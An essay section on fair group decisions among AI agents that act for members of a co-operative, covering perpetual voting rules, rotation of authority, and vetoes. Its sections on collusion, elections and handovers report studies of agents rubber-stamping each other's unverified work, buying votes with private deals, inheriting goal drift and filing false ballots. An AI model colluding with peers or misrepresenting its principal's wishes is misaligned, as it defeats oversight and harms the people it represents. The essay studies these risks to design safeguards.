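Lackner proved that no rule can meet the stronger requirement that every voter always reaches her quota, rounded down. For example, if eight members vote on three yes-or-no questions and each holds a different one of the eight possible combinations of answers, one member will lose all three votes whatever the group decides. Her quota is 1.5, because half the group, including her, shares her answer on each question.

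Guarantees for groups are easier to give. Chandak and colleagues study one called proportional justified representation. If a share α of the voters agree on some option in a share β of the rounds, then at least α × β of all decisions, rounded down, must please someone in that group. If three of eight members agree in 40 weeks out of 52, at least 15 decisions must therefore please one or more of them. This guarantee is weak because different decisions might please different members. A stronger version requires that at least one member approve of the full number, but no rule that decides week by week can always meet it.

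Planning ahead makes the stronger guarantee easier to meet. *Full Justified Representation in Temporal Voting* (2026) considers an AI assistant that arranges a group's week, with ballots that may come from models of what each person likes. When all the ballots are in before the first decision, software can quickly find a programme that meets the guarantee, or check one that somebody else proposes. The co-operative could therefore settle a whole quarter's Fridays at once, if members know in advance what they will want.

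### Phragmén and Consensus

A serious flaw of the 1/(1+s) rule is that a period of agreement can cause a long dry spell for the minority. Suppose all eight members agree to store materials in the common room during 40 weeks of building repairs, so everyone has 40 wins. When the old dispute resumes, events start with a weight of 5/41 against 3/41 for prayer and win 28 weeks in a row before prayer wins one. A longer period of agreement would produce a longer dry spell. Lackner and Maly (2023), in *Proportional Decisions in Perpetual Voting*, proved that every rule whose weights depend only on a count of wins, or only on a count of losses, allows dry spells of any length.

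They recommend two more complicated rules. Perpetual Phragmén, named after a nineteenth-century Swedish mathematician, treats each decision as a load of 1 that its supporters must carry. For every group G of voters who share an approved option, the software works out the load that each member would have if the group won:

load(G) = (1 + sum of the members' present loads) / (number of members).

The group with the lowest result wins, and that result becomes the load of each of its members. In week 1, choosing events would give each supporter a load of 1/5 and choosing prayer would give each supporter 1/3, so events win. In week 2, choosing events again would raise the load of its five supporters to 2/5 each, so prayer wins at 1/3. If preferences stay fixed, the winners come in the same order as in the table.

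Perpetual Consensus works with weights that start at 1. After each decision all n voters gain 1, and those who approved the winner share a charge of n equally. If m voters with positive weight approved the winner, then

new weight = old weight + 1 − n/m for each of those m voters, and

new weight = old weight + 1 for everyone else.

If a voter's weight falls to zero or below, their vote doesn't count until the weight is positive again. After events win in week 1, each of the five has a weight of 1 + 1 − 8/5 = 0.4 and each of the three has a weight of 2, so prayer wins week 2 by 6 to 2. By the end of week 8, the split is again 5 to 3 and everyone's weight is back to exactly 1.

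Lackner and Maly's guarantees for the two rules apply to closed groups, whose members always vote alike and share no approved option with anyone outside. Phragmén gives such a group at least its proportional share of decisions, rounded down, while Consensus gives it at most its share, rounded up. With only two groups, either guarantee protects the minority equally, because capping the majority's share leaves the remaining decisions to the minority. With several small minorities, a cap on each group no longer ensures that every group gets its share. Whether one rule can satisfy both guarantees is an open question.

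Both rules also limit dry spells, as the table shows for eight voters. The last row shows the Rotating Dictator, a rule under which voters take turns deciding alone. *Perpetual Voting* (Lackner and Maly, 2021) uses it as a cautionary example.

| Rule | Longest possible dry spell | Promise to a group with fixed preferences | Unanimous items leave other results unchanged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | No limit | None | Yes |
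| Weight 1/(1+s) | No limit | At least its share | No |
| Perpetual Phragmén | 14 decisions (2n − 2) | At least its share | No |
| Perpetual Consensus | At most 21 decisions | At most its share | Yes |
| Rotating Dictator | 7 decisions (n − 1) | Its exact share after every n decisions | No |

The Rotating Dictator has the shortest possible dry spells, but it considers only one of the eight members' preferences each week. If the week's decider would accept either yoga or a film, the rule may pick yoga even if the other seven want the film. A low limit on dry spells is therefore not enough to recommend a rule.

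The limits for Phragmén and Consensus are worst cases, and 14 weeks is still a long time to wait for a place to pray. The two-week wait in the co-operative suggests that a group whose wishes stay the same would wait far less in practice.

Drawing a member by lot each week would be simpler than any of this, and fair on average. But the prayer group would have a 2% chance of getting nothing in eight weeks and a 24% chance of losing any given three weeks in a row. In Lackner's simulations, with 20 voters and 20 decisions, such a lottery did worse than most of the perpetual rules.

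### Who writes the agenda

An example shows why the last column of the table matters. Suppose the co-operative uses Phragmén and the chair adds one item that everybody supports, such as fixing the boiler, after each Friday vote. Events win the first Friday, which leaves the five who voted for them with loads of 0.2 and the three in the prayer group with 0. All eight then approve the boiler, and the formula gives everyone the same load, (1 + 5 × 0.2) / 8 = 0.25, so the loads no longer reflect who lost on Friday. Events win again the next Friday, and if the chair keeps adding items that everybody supports, such as new light bulbs, the prayer group never gets an evening.

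All the guarantees hold, even though the three never get what they care about. They approve of the outcome of every second decision, so they never go long without an outcome they approve of, and they receive more than their proportional share of such outcomes.

One of Lackner's basic requirements is immunity to "fake" decisions on the agenda, and Consensus meets it. When all eight voters have positive weight, a unanimous item subtracts 8/8 = 1 from each voter's weight and then adds 1 back, leaving the weights unchanged. This is a strong reason to prefer Consensus when one side controls the agenda, despite its weaker limit on dry spells.

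Consensus does not stop a chair from adding trivial but disputed items to the agenda. Anyone who can read the ledger can work out when prayer is next due to win and schedule a vote on the colour of the noticeboard for then. The three who want prayer then win the noticeboard vote instead of Friday evening. Bundling also distorts the result. If the members vote on a whole year's timetable as one item, events take every evening of the first year and prayer takes every evening of the second.

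Keeping a separate ledger for each subject would prevent most of this, because a win on the noticeboard would no longer count against a side when Fridays are decided. Someone would then have to decide which ledger each item belongs in, and that power is also valuable. Rotating the chair would make it harder for one side to hold on to that power.

### How much losing is unavoidable

Kozachinskiy, Shen and Steifer (2025), in *Optimal bounds for dissatisfaction in perpetual voting*, worked out when a voting rule can ensure that nobody loses often. The answer depends on the conflict number. With two options, this is the largest number of rounds in which any one pair of voters has no option that both approve. With k options, it is the largest number of rounds in which any one group of up to k voters has no option that all of them approve.

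If the conflict number is C and each round has k options, an opponent who chooses the voters' preferences can always force someone to lose at least C/k times. The opponent makes k voters each reject a different option in the same C rounds. Every choice in those rounds disappoints one of them, so one of them must lose at least C/k times. In the co-operative, each member of the prayer group clashes with each of the other five in all 52 weeks, so with two options someone must lose at least 26 times.

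To reach that minimum, the rule would have to give each side 26 evenings, so three people would get their way as often as five. Under the proportional rules, the three lose 33 times. Keeping the worst-off voter's losses low is therefore a different aim from sharing decisions in proportion to group size.

The results are more encouraging when conflicts are rare. Over T decisions, some strategy limits each voter's losses to roughly T^(1−1/k) × C^(1/k), apart from logarithmic factors, which is a shrinking share of T if C grows more slowly than T. The proof does not yield a practical method, but Kozachinskiy and colleagues also give a simple rule with a somewhat worse bound. Each voter's weight grows by a small fixed percentage each time she loses, and the software picks the option that adds least to the total weight.

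The percentage has to be small, because always favouring whoever has lost most can go badly wrong. Suppose Ann wants pizza, Ben wants curry and the other six members will eat either. Ann gets her way, so Ben has one loss. The next week Ben wants pizza and the other six want curry. Ben is the only person with a loss, so the rule gives him pizza and all six lose. Ann and Ben then stop caring where they eat, and the next pair goes through the same two steps. By the eighth week someone has lost four times, although no two members ever clashed more than once. Majority vote on the same ballots would have left nobody with more than two losses.

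Majority vote also has a bad case, in which one member loses every vote, each time to a different pair of opponents, and so has clashed only once with each of them.

### False reports of losing

Any rule that compensates losers gives voters a reason to pretend they lost. Suppose everyone wants a summer party, but the three prayer agents falsely vote against it. The party still wins, by five to three. Consensus then deducts voting weight only from the five who voted for the party, so prayer wins the following Friday by a weighted vote of 6 to 2. If the three had voted honestly, events would have won that Friday.

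Lackner, Maly and Nardi (2023), in *Free-Riding in Multi-Issue Decisions*, call this free-riding. For two broad families of rules, one of which includes the 1/(1+s) rule, they proved that voters can free-ride under every rule except the one that ignores past decisions. Borodin and Lueger show that voters can also free-ride under Phragmén, which belongs to neither family. Suppose three voters all want option *a* in the first round, but each wants a different option in the second. If all three are honest, each carries a load of 1/3 and a tie-break decides the second round. A voter who pretends not to want *a* in the first round carries no load and wins the second outright. Under this rule, lying can help a voter only in later rounds, never in the current one.

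Free-riding is risky under most rules that decide one issue at a time. The extra weight may win the voter an early dispute but leave too little weight to win two later ones. In simulations by Lackner and colleagues, the risk of ending up worse off was significant, although gains were more common. A voter who wants to know in advance whether a lie will help needs everyone's preferences on all the coming issues, and even then the calculation is hard in general.

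This is less reassuring for AI agents than for people. The calculation is hard in general but easy with eight members and a handful of decisions, and agents that confer before voting learn a lot about one another's preferences. An agent that tries to get its principal as many evenings as possible might also start free-riding without anyone asking it to. The co-operative could forbid false ballots and compare a sample of ballots with what members say they want. This check would probably catch a crude lie about a party, but not a slightly exaggerated dislike of film nights.

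Lying can also hurt the liar's allies. The guarantee of proportional justified representation covers groups whose ballots agree, so a member who votes differently for tactical reasons can stop her group from qualifying. Borodin and Lueger prove that one such voter could, in principle, make the group lose a number of decisions that grows in proportion to the number of rounds.

They also show that Serial Dictator, a relative of the Rotating Dictator, is completely safe from lying and falls short of that guarantee by at most a fixed number of decisions, however long the series. Safety from lying therefore seems to require giving up compromise within each decision, which is probably a bad trade for eight neighbours.

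### Voting for members who are away

The ledger assumes that everyone votes every time. If the software records an absent member as approving nothing, it also counts her as having lost the vote. Under Consensus she gains weight with every meeting she misses, and under Phragmén she takes on no load for those meetings. In both cases she returns with more influence than the members who attended.

*Artificial Delegates Resolve Fairness Issues in Perpetual Voting with Partial Turnout* (Shah, Abels and colleagues, 2025) tests a remedy in simulation. A delegate is a small statistical model that learns from one member's past ballots and votes only when she is away. It estimates how much she cares about each feature of an option, such as cost or feasibility, and how good an option must be before she would approve it. The simulated group had 14 voters in the majority and 6 in the minority. They made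 50 decisions, each with five options, and every option had five features. The researchers averaged the results over 100 runs.

Absences lengthened the worst dry spells under all three perpetual rules in the test. Delegates shortened them to nearly what they were with everyone present, until members missed more than half the votes and the delegates had too few ballots to learn from. Quota compliance, the share of voters who were neither below nor above their quota, hardly changed with absences, probably because both camps lost voters at the same rate. Delegates barely changed it under Phragmén and slightly lowered it under Consensus. Majority vote sometimes became fairer when voters were absent, since the minority could win when enough of the majority were missing.

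These conditions favoured the delegates, because the simulated voters had fixed tastes and judged options by the same kind of formula that the delegates were fitting. When Shah and colleagues made the voters' choices more erratic, dry spells grew longer and the delegates' outcomes matched the real ones slightly less often.

Chandak and colleagues trained one model per country on real human judgments from the Moral Machine survey about whom a self-driving car should spare in an accident. The models then voted on new dilemmas. Unless the countries largely agreed, proportional rules spread satisfaction more evenly among them than a single model trained on everyone's answers did. This setup is closer to the co-operative's situation, but the models again voted without communicating.

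A misreading does more damage under perpetual voting than under majority vote. Suppose one of the three prayer agents wrongly concludes that its member prefers events. Under majority vote nothing changes, because prayer was losing anyway. Under the 1/(1+s) rule, six agents now back events and two back prayer, so prayer gets two evenings in eight instead of three. The six events evenings also count in the ledger as wins for the misrepresented member, who did not want them, and this lowers her weight in every other dispute.

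An agent that gives way to its peers during discussion has the same effect. If the three agents conform before the vote, the ledger records a unanimous decision and the three members lose their claim to the next turn. The ledger should therefore record the blind first votes. Members should also be able to see and correct their own entries, because a person who knows she has not prayed in the room for two months will notice an error that no formula can detect.

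### Decisions that matter more than others

All these rules give every decision equal weight, so a Friday during Ramadan counts the same as any other Friday, although it may matter far more to the three. Lackner suggests letting those who consider an issue critical win it and giving priority later to those who yielded, but leaves open how to turn this into a rule. Storable votes, an older proposal by the economist Alessandra Casella, let people save votes and use several at once on what matters most to them. This reflects how strongly people care, but it also rewards skill at saving and using votes, so a member with a better agent would get more than her share.

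Turn-taking works worst for decisions that nobody can undo. If the five outvote the three and sell the common room, the three are still owed a turn, but they can no longer use it to choose what happens in the room. The minority could also force the sale. If it comes up in week 2, the 1/(1+s) rule gives the five a combined weight of 2.5 and the three a weight of 3, because the three lost an earlier vote about a film night. The three could then sell the room against the wishes of the other five.

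Lackner warns that the arguments for perpetual voting may not apply to high-stakes political decisions, especially where some voters hold extreme and harmful views. The co-operative should keep the sale out of the ledger and protect the room with a veto or a high voting threshold.

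## Rotating who holds authority

Rotating authority means passing certain jobs from one holder to the next, regardless of who has been winning votes. These jobs include writing the agenda, summarising the members' submissions and holding the stop button. A turn-taking rule decides which group gets the common room on a given Friday, but not who does these jobs, and anyone who holds one of them can undo the result.

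The protection that rotation gives depends on what changes. If the chair passes from Ann's agent to Ben's, the new chair may represent different wishes, even if both agents run on the same model. If the co-operative replaces the orchestrator's model but the events group keeps writing its instructions, the orchestrator still represents the same wishes. Rotating the chair among the members gives the three some protection from the five, while changing models mainly protects everyone from one model's blind spots.

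A role also has to exist outside an agent's instructions. *Beyond Division of Labor* (2026) notes that older multi-agent systems defined each role separately from the agent holding it and could make violations impossible, whereas nothing enforces a role that consists only of a prompt. An agent told that it is no longer chair may keep acting as chair, so the software should withdraw the chair's permissions from it.

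### Setting up a rotation

A shorter term limits the damage one holder can do but gives the holder less time to learn the job. With quarterly terms, a full rotation through the eight members takes two years. Software can end each term automatically, so nobody has to remember to remove the old chair. *Behavioral Governance for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) describes one way to do this, in which the owner signs a long-term grant with a fixed expiry date and the system then issues a short-lived permission for each task.

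The protocol in *Reaching Agreement Among Reasoning LLM Agents* (2025) replaces a leader when the other agents can no longer reach it. This protects the group if a leader crashes, but a biased leader that keeps responding to messages could stay in charge indefinitely.

A fixed order is simple, but its cycle can coincide with the turn-taking cycle. Under the 1/(1+s) rule, prayer evenings fall in weeks 2, 5 and 8 of every eight. If the members also chair for one week each in a fixed order, the same three people chair every prayer evening, and they may all belong to the events group. Drawing lots prevents this repetition but can leave a group out. Over four quarterly draws, there is a 15% chance that none of the three prayer members gets the chair. If nobody may serve twice until everyone has served once, the chance falls to 7%, and all three will have had a term after two years.

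Eligibility rules can change these odds much more. Suppose chairs must have organised an event before, and this rules out two of the prayer group's three members and no one else. The group would then chair one term in six instead of three in eight. Barring everyone with a stake in the dispute would leave no one to chair, since all eight members have a stake in Fridays.

A departing chair should not be able to alter the ledger of past wins, the blind first votes, the rotation order or any evening a group has already won. She could still sign a three-year contract with a film club on her last day, before her permissions expire, so the co-operative would need a separate limit on commitments that outlast her term.

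### Fixed, elected and rotating managers

The Hierarchical Game, from *The Politician, the Liar, and the Obedient Worker* (Seyedin, Yun and colleagues, 2026), is the most direct test of rotation with language models. Five agents each receive 20 tokens a round and privately decide how many to put into a shared pool. The software multiplies the pool by 1.6 and splits it equally. Each token an agent contributes returns only 0.32 tokens to that agent, so a purely selfish agent contributes nothing. If all five contribute everything, each ends the round with 32 tokens instead of 20.

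One agent is the manager. It sees what each agent contributed, while the others see only the total, and it can spend up to 10 tokens on punishments and 10 on rewards. Each punishment token takes three tokens from the target, and each reward token gives it three. A fixed manager stays for all 20 rounds. An elected manager faces a vote every five rounds, after speeches and private messages, and the candidate with the most votes wins. Rotating managers take turns in a set order, each serving one round.

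Cooperation was highest under fixed managers, lower under elected ones and lowest under rotating ones. But the study counts an agent as cooperating if it gives anything at all, and the groups' earnings followed a different pattern. The table shows the average number of tokens each agent gained when all five ran on the same model, and the number of private deals agents offered per 100 turns in games with elections.

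| Model | Gain, fixed | Gain, elected | Gain, rotating | Deals, no salary | Deals, salary |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 340 | 334 | 340 | 20.0 | 23.8 |
| Grok 3 | 330 | 310 | 309 | 0 | 1.4 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 323 | 328 | 326 | 0 | 7.2 |
| DeepSeek V3 | 310 | 296 | 305 | 0 | 4.2 |
| GPT-4o | 279 | 270 | 305 | 0 | 0 |
| Qwen Plus | 227 | 230 | 209 | 12.0 | 26.0 |

The gains, averaged over the six models, are about 302 tokens under fixed managers, 295 under elected ones and 299 under rotating ones. By this measure rotation does slightly better than election, and only Qwen does clearly worse with it.

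Neither ranking deserves much weight, because Seyedin and colleagues ran each setup at most five times and give no estimates of variance. Gemini groups with no manager and no communication cooperated 96% of the time in one experiment and 55.5% in another, a far larger difference than most of the differences between kinds of manager.

The manager may also matter less than it seems, because agents in the managed games could talk to each other. Grok cooperated 16% of the time with neither talk nor a manager, 95% with talk alone, and 100% with both. Qwen reached 62% with talk alone, within its range of 56% to 76% under managers.

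Elections almost never replaced the manager. Groups running on a single model kept their first elected manager in all 27 later elections. Mixed groups replaced theirs in 4 of 48 (8.3%), and in all four cases the job passed between Claude and Grok. Incumbents won without unanimous support because the other candidates split the opposing vote.

Seyedin and colleagues conclude that designers should build in safeguards such as term limits. The elections show that voting is a poor substitute for fixed terms if the aim is to rotate the manager's job, but not that the incumbents deserved to lose. In a group of five copies, every challenger is the same model as the manager, and the mixed groups with elected managers already cooperated at least 99% of the time.

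When managers earned a salary of five tokens a round, Gemini, DeepSeek and Grok began offering private deals in their campaigns, and Qwen offered them more than twice as often. A typical offer promised rewards in return for a vote. The parties kept 18% of the deals that the researchers could trace to the end, while voters broke 39% and managers broke 33%. Deal-making declined when managers instead had to pay three tokens a round.

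Rotating authority on a timetable has an advantage over elections because there are no votes to buy. Agents could still trade favours across terms, each promising to treat the other leniently when its turn came. The researchers did not test rotating managers together with a salary.

Elections worked better in another experiment. In Faulkner, Deshpande and colleagues (2026), *Evaluating Cooperation in LLM Social Groups through Elected Leadership*, agents harvest a shared resource that runs out if they take too much. In every cycle, candidates propose harvesting policies and the group votes. Groups with elected leaders did better than those with fixed leaders or none, with social welfare up 55.4% and survival time up 128.6%. The experiment had no rotating leaders. Agents could choose between the candidates' policies, which may explain why voting helped more than it did in the Hierarchical Game.

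Elections may also strengthen existing factions. In a transcript from *Prompted Identity Degrades Cooperation in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026), one agent urges another to "present a unified Gpt front" against a Qwen candidate. In the Hierarchical Game, however, telling agents which models the others ran on made no difference to cooperation.

The Hierarchical Game used models that were already old when the study appeared in August 2026. It also has limited relevance to minorities, because every agent wants more tokens and the pool is split equally. If three of a group's eight members want a place to pray, a chair could achieve perfect cooperation by getting all eight to contribute to a film-night fund, but the three would still have no place to pray.

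### Rotation against collusion

Suppose the co-operative has a second agent check the orchestrator's weekly summary against the blind first votes. Because checking takes effort, the two agents might start approving each other's work without reading it. This would be collusion, meaning cooperation between agents that breaks the rules.

Regulatory agencies move staff around because people who oversee the same company for years can come to think as it does. In *Mapping Human Anti-collusion Mechanisms to Multi-agent AI Systems*, Idowu, Almasoud and Alfahid (2026) propose doing the same with AI agents by periodically changing the model version, the partners an agent deals with and the agents that oversee it. They argue that collusion depends on stable relationships, so frequent change should prevent it from becoming established. The paper has no experiment of its own.

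*On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (Keppo, Li and colleagues, 2026) tests markets with different kinds of sellers, but it does not test rotation. Two patient language-model agents set prices 22% above the competitive level. When a large version of the model was paired with a smaller one, the smaller followed the larger one's lead and prices were still 21% above that level. Pairing a language model with a different kind of learning algorithm reduced the excess to between 2% and 8%.

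The evidence on changing partners is better. *Persistent Partners Raise Prices Among Learning Agents* (Arslan, Kim and Xiao, 2026) compared pairs of pricing agents that stayed together with pairs that were reshuffled at intervals. Keeping the same partner raised profits in all 20 paired runs, on average by 27% of the gap between competitive and monopoly profit. These agents set prices using a simple learning table, so the result may not carry over to language models. In a smaller test, two Qwen models showed the effect when they couldn't see the rival's price, but only inconsistently when they could. Models from two other families did not show it.

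Replacing an agent after collusion has formed works less well. In *Sticky Collusion*, Cahyono (2026) had two agents check each other's programming work. The rules allowed an agent to accept the other's work only after reading its complete log, but the logs were far too long for the message channel, and agents were rewarded for accepting anyway. Once a pair had twice accepted each other's work in the same episode, Cahyono replaced one agent with a newcomer that had no memory of those exchanges.

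When the reward had stopped, the newcomer never accepted unverified work, although the remaining agent often did. When the reward continued, collusion returned within five episodes in 69 of 90 runs, even though the newcomer was a different model. When both agents were new, in the same mixes of models, collusion formed in 38 of 90 runs. Replacing both agents is therefore better than replacing one, but neither removes the reason to collude.

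Fixing the cause worked much better. Once the channel could carry complete logs, the colluding agents accepted deliberately faulty work in only 2 of 135 cases. The co-operative should therefore check that its overseer can receive all eight first votes before it starts rotating overseers.

Rotating copies of one model does little to catch that model's mistakes. Fortuna and Bertalanič (2026), in *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models*, asked 15 small and mid-sized open models questions that call for rough numerical estimates. The errors of two answers from the same model had a correlation of 0.906, compared with 0.591 for answers from different models. If ρ is the correlation, N answers carry as much information as

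N / (1 + (N − 1)ρ)

independent ones. Eight copies of one model then count as about 1.1 independent judges, and eight different models as about 1.6. An overseer that takes over from its own copy will probably miss what its predecessor missed. Whether models share blind spots about values to the same degree is unknown.

Choosing overseers from different model families does not guarantee that they will make different errors. In *Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?* (2026), an auditor from another family shared as many errors with the judge it was meant to check as one from the same family did. Pairing a model that was reluctant to reach verdicts with one that reached them readily did help. The co-operative could test candidate overseers on old summaries with known omissions and choose ones that miss different omissions.

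### Ninety days in a role

*Ethics as a foundation*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, extends rotation to a whole society to prevent a permanent political or bureaucratic elite. AI systems guard the rules, and people take turns as Supervisor, as Executor, who carries out decisions, and as Guardian of Doubt, who questions them. No term may exceed 90 days, though the author would adjust the length to prevent mental overload. Overload is also a concern for people who review AI agents' work.

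In a follow-up comment, the author considers the objection that changing roles every 90 days could cause chaos in complex operations such as small nuclear reactors, and that institutions would lose their memory. The author replies that people would rotate only within their field, with nuclear engineers replacing nuclear engineers and doctors replacing doctors. The proposal also calls for early assessment of people's abilities and training in related fields.

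This answers the worry about competence reasonably well, but it gives up part of the original aim. Engineers who take turns supervising one another have the same training and probably similar views on acceptable risk. The profession stays in charge even though no individual does, and whoever runs the assessments decides who may enter it. In the co-operative, rotating the chair among experienced event organisers would keep the room running smoothly but would not improve the prayer group's position. The post reports no trial of the scheme, so the 90-day figure is a guess.

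### What a change of holder costs

AI agents can lose knowledge when one takes over a task from another. *Handoff Debt* (2026) measured this with coding agents that took over unfinished tasks. With a summary from its predecessor, one model needed 46% fewer steps than with the code alone and solved 5 percentage points more of the tasks. Another needed 33% fewer steps. No single format for the notes was best for every model.

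Some knowledge never reaches the notes because the outgoing agent hasn't worked it out yet. In *Agents Cannot Hand Over What They Have Not Yet Understood* (2026), a chain of agents explored small worlds with hidden rules, and each left its successor a 300-character note. Letting the note's writer consult the full record of earlier attempts recovered 70% to 82% of the lost performance in the worlds where the loss was largest. A chair who serves one week might never notice that prayer disappears from the summary whenever there is a birthday. Her successor could notice if the co-operative keeps all the old summaries.

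Short handover notes can also weaken protections. *When "Must" Becomes "Maybe"* (2026) tests handovers that turn a firm stop into a caveat or make dissent look like agreement. A note could, for instance, change "Prayer has the room on the 14th" to "some members would like the room on the 14th".

Handing over everything has its own risk. In *Inherited Goal Drift* (Menon, Saebo and colleagues, 2026), agents took over a stock-trading simulation from a weaker model that had strayed from its instructions to maximise profit. Several models that followed the same instructions when starting fresh copied the drift when they took over. Of the models tested, all from 2025 or earlier, only GPT-5.1 resisted consistently across the settings. If months of summaries leave out prayer, a new orchestrator that reads them may reasonably infer that it should leave prayer out too.

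The co-operative could therefore have software pass on the votes, the ledger and the firm commitments word for word, and archive the old orchestrator's reasoning for its successor to consult only when needed. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) recommends recording every handover and marking the source of each item in an agent's memory, which would help a successor tell a rule from a habit. Nobody seems to have tested this combination.

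Rotation is easiest to justify for the chair. Setting an agenda gives the chair many chances to favour its own side, and it takes so little specialised knowledge that even monthly terms would do little harm. But an agent negotiating the sale of the room may spend months learning what each buyer will accept, so it would be better to let that agent finish and rotate the members who oversee it.

Even a well-run rotation protects the three only on average. If the chair is chosen by lot, there is a five in eight chance that a member of the events group holds it in the week the sale comes up.

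## Vetoes, high thresholds and opt-outs

A chair from the events group can put the sale of the common room on the agenda, but the co-operative can set rules under which five of the eight votes are not enough to pass it. A high threshold, or supermajority, raises the number of votes a decision needs, for example to six of eight. A veto lets a particular person or group block a decision that has enough votes to pass. An opt-out lets the decision go ahead but exempts the people who object, who may then follow their own rule.

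A high threshold works the same way no matter who objects. If the sale needs six votes, any three members can stop it, including three film enthusiasts who want to keep their screen. Giving the prayer group a veto would require someone to decide who belongs to it.

### How many votes can block

If a decision needs q of N votes, the smallest group that can block it has

N − q + 1

members. At six of eight, that is 8 − 6 + 1 = 3, so the three members who pray can stop the sale if they all vote against it.

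The three can block the sale only if all three of their agents vote against it. Suppose each of these agents has a 10% chance of backing the sale by mistake, perhaps because it misread its member or conformed to the others. If the mistakes are independent, all three agents vote correctly only 73% of the time (0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9). Otherwise, the five can sell the room. A higher threshold protects the three better but also lets mistakes block decisions that everyone wants. The last column of the table shows this effect for a proposal that all eight members support, when each agent has a 10% chance of wrongly voting against it.

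| Votes needed | Members who can block | Chance that the three stop the sale | Chance that mistakes block a proposal everyone supports |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 of 8 | 4 | 0% | 0.5% |
| 6 of 8 | 3 | 73% | 4% |
| 7 of 8 | 2 | 97% | 19% |
| 8 of 8 | 1 | 99.9% | 57% |

Requiring seven of eight votes may be best for the sale, since a mistaken block does little harm if the members can vote again a week later, but it would be a poor rule for buying light bulbs. Copies of one model also tend to share their errors. If a mistake always affected all eight agents at once, the popular proposal would fail 10% of the time under every threshold in the table.

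The effect of a threshold also depends on whether absent members are included in the total. If selling the room requires votes from six of the eight members, an absence has the same effect as a vote against. If it requires three-quarters of the votes cast, the five who want to sell can win by five votes to one when two of the three opponents are away.

### What a veto keeps in place

A veto favours existing arrangements, whether or not they are fair. Suppose the co-operative's founding rules ban religious gatherings in the common room, and changing them takes six votes. The three members of the prayer group and two members of the events group vote to lift the ban, but they are one vote short, so it stays. The same threshold that would protect the prayer group from the sale now prevents it from meeting in the common room.

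A veto protects whatever happens by default when no decision passes. Whoever chooses that default therefore controls what the veto protects. If the co-operative rents the room and needs six votes to renew the lease each year, any three members can close the room by refusing to renew. The default is easy to overlook with agents, because software often renews a contract or repeats last week's schedule unless somebody intervenes.

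The co-operative could require six votes only for steps that nobody can undo. Selling the room would then need six votes, while lifting the ban would need only five. This would solve much of the problem, but doing nothing can also cause permanent damage. If the roof leaks and the repair needs an irrevocable loan, three members could block the loan and the ceiling could collapse.

### Separate rules for separate groups

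*Memetic Capture* (Sahoo, 2026) proposes combining high thresholds with opt-outs to govern AI systems that shape culture, such as companion chatbots. Citizens' assemblies, drawn by lot with guaranteed seats for cultural minorities, would set binding requirements for these systems. Requirements that bind every community would need a supermajority. Where communities' values conflict, each could have its own requirements for systems used mainly by its members and opt out of general requirements that clash with its values. For values that can't be quantified, community members would write an assessment, and regulators would have to document a response.

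A companion chatbot suits this scheme because it can follow different rules for different users. One community might worry most about emotional dependence, another about chatbots replacing advice from relatives. The co-operative could similarly let the prayer group set the rules for its own evenings. But three members cannot opt out of the sale and keep using the room.

Opting out can also shift costs to others. If the film licence costs £400 a year, eight members pay £50 each. If the three opt out, the other five pay £80 each.

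Sahoo gives no figure for the supermajority and no rule for deciding which matters concern everyone and which belong to one community. How a matter is classified would settle many disputes. The three would need other members' support to get a Friday evening if Friday evenings concern the whole co-operative, but not if Friday prayer is the group's own affair. The written assessments offer even weaker protection, since regulators can reply to an objection without changing anything.

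An opt-out for a community may also bind members who disagree with its leaders. Sahoo acknowledges that asking what a community values can fix in place an identity that its members dispute, and proposes regular reviews.

To keep up with AI companies, Sahoo's untested policy proposal would require review and approval before new kinds of application are released. Sahoo proves that a new kind of application causes no cultural harm during this review, but only because nobody is using it yet. The proof leaves out what people lose by waiting, and approved systems meanwhile keep running.

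### A committee with a veto

*Dial E for Ethical Enforcement* (Sahoo, Jain and colleagues, 2026) proposes a veto over the transfer and deployment of AI research for purposes such as autonomous weapons or mass surveillance. Researchers could still investigate and publish what they liked. A sample university committee has three researchers, two ethics or policy experts, two community representatives and a lawyer. It can block a use with five of its eight votes and has 30 days to decide. Researchers can appeal, and the committee reviews every veto annually.

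The closest precedent in the paper is the ethics board that must approve medical research before it begins. Nuclear non-proliferation is a more awkward precedent because vetoes can weaken its enforcement. Sahoo and colleagues acknowledge that a country with a veto in the United Nations Security Council can shield itself and its allies from sanctions.

The aim is for the communities most exposed to harm to hold the veto themselves. But the two community representatives on the sample committee need three more votes to use it, and the blocking formula lets any four members prevent a veto. For military grants, a failure to decide within 30 days counts as permission, so four reluctant members could let a grant through by never agreeing. If the co-operative copied this rule for the sale, the three would need a missed deadline to count as refusal instead.

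The paper's mathematical model assumes that a veto makes 100% of responsibility enforceable, so it does not show that vetoes work. Without a veto, the model puts the enforceable share at α^(n−1)/n, where n is the number of organisations or people in the chain and α is the chance that each coordinates. With six of them and α at 0.95, the share is about 13%.

Sahoo and colleagues respond to the objection that vetoes slow research down by arguing that a review takes 30 to 60 days in projects that last years, and covers only a narrow set of uses. This is a good answer for a research licence and probably for the sale of a building, but not for most of what agents do. Thirty days would cover four Fridays in the common room, and for an agent responding to a cyberattack, a review that long would amount to a refusal. Decisions that can wait for such a review are often the ones that most need a veto.

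### An agent with a veto

*Proposal*, a post on OpenAI's community forum, describes three agents for use in a military or other crisis. The first suggests aggressive options, the second weighs the trade-offs, and the third looks only for ways to reduce conflict. The third agent can veto or delay an escalation when risk crosses a set threshold. Humans can override it, and the system keeps a record for them.

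This is fast and gives a human authority over the veto. The post suggests testing it in war games and counting the escalations it misses and those it blocks needlessly, but reports no results. Needless blocks matter because inaction can also make a crisis worse.

The design might not help a minority. In the co-operative, an agent designed only to reduce conflict might conclude that conflict would fall fastest if the three stopped asking for Fridays. An agent instructed to block irreversible steps would serve the three better, because it could stop the sale without taking a side on who should use the room.

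### Northern Ireland's petition of concern

Political institutions have used vetoes long enough to show how people behave with them. Members of the Northern Ireland Assembly register as unionist, nationalist or other. Under the *Northern Ireland Act 1998*, any 30 members could lodge a petition of concern about any matter due for a vote. The matter then needed cross-community support, which means either a majority that includes most of the unionists and most of the nationalists voting, or 60% of all votes with support from at least 40% of the voting members on each side.

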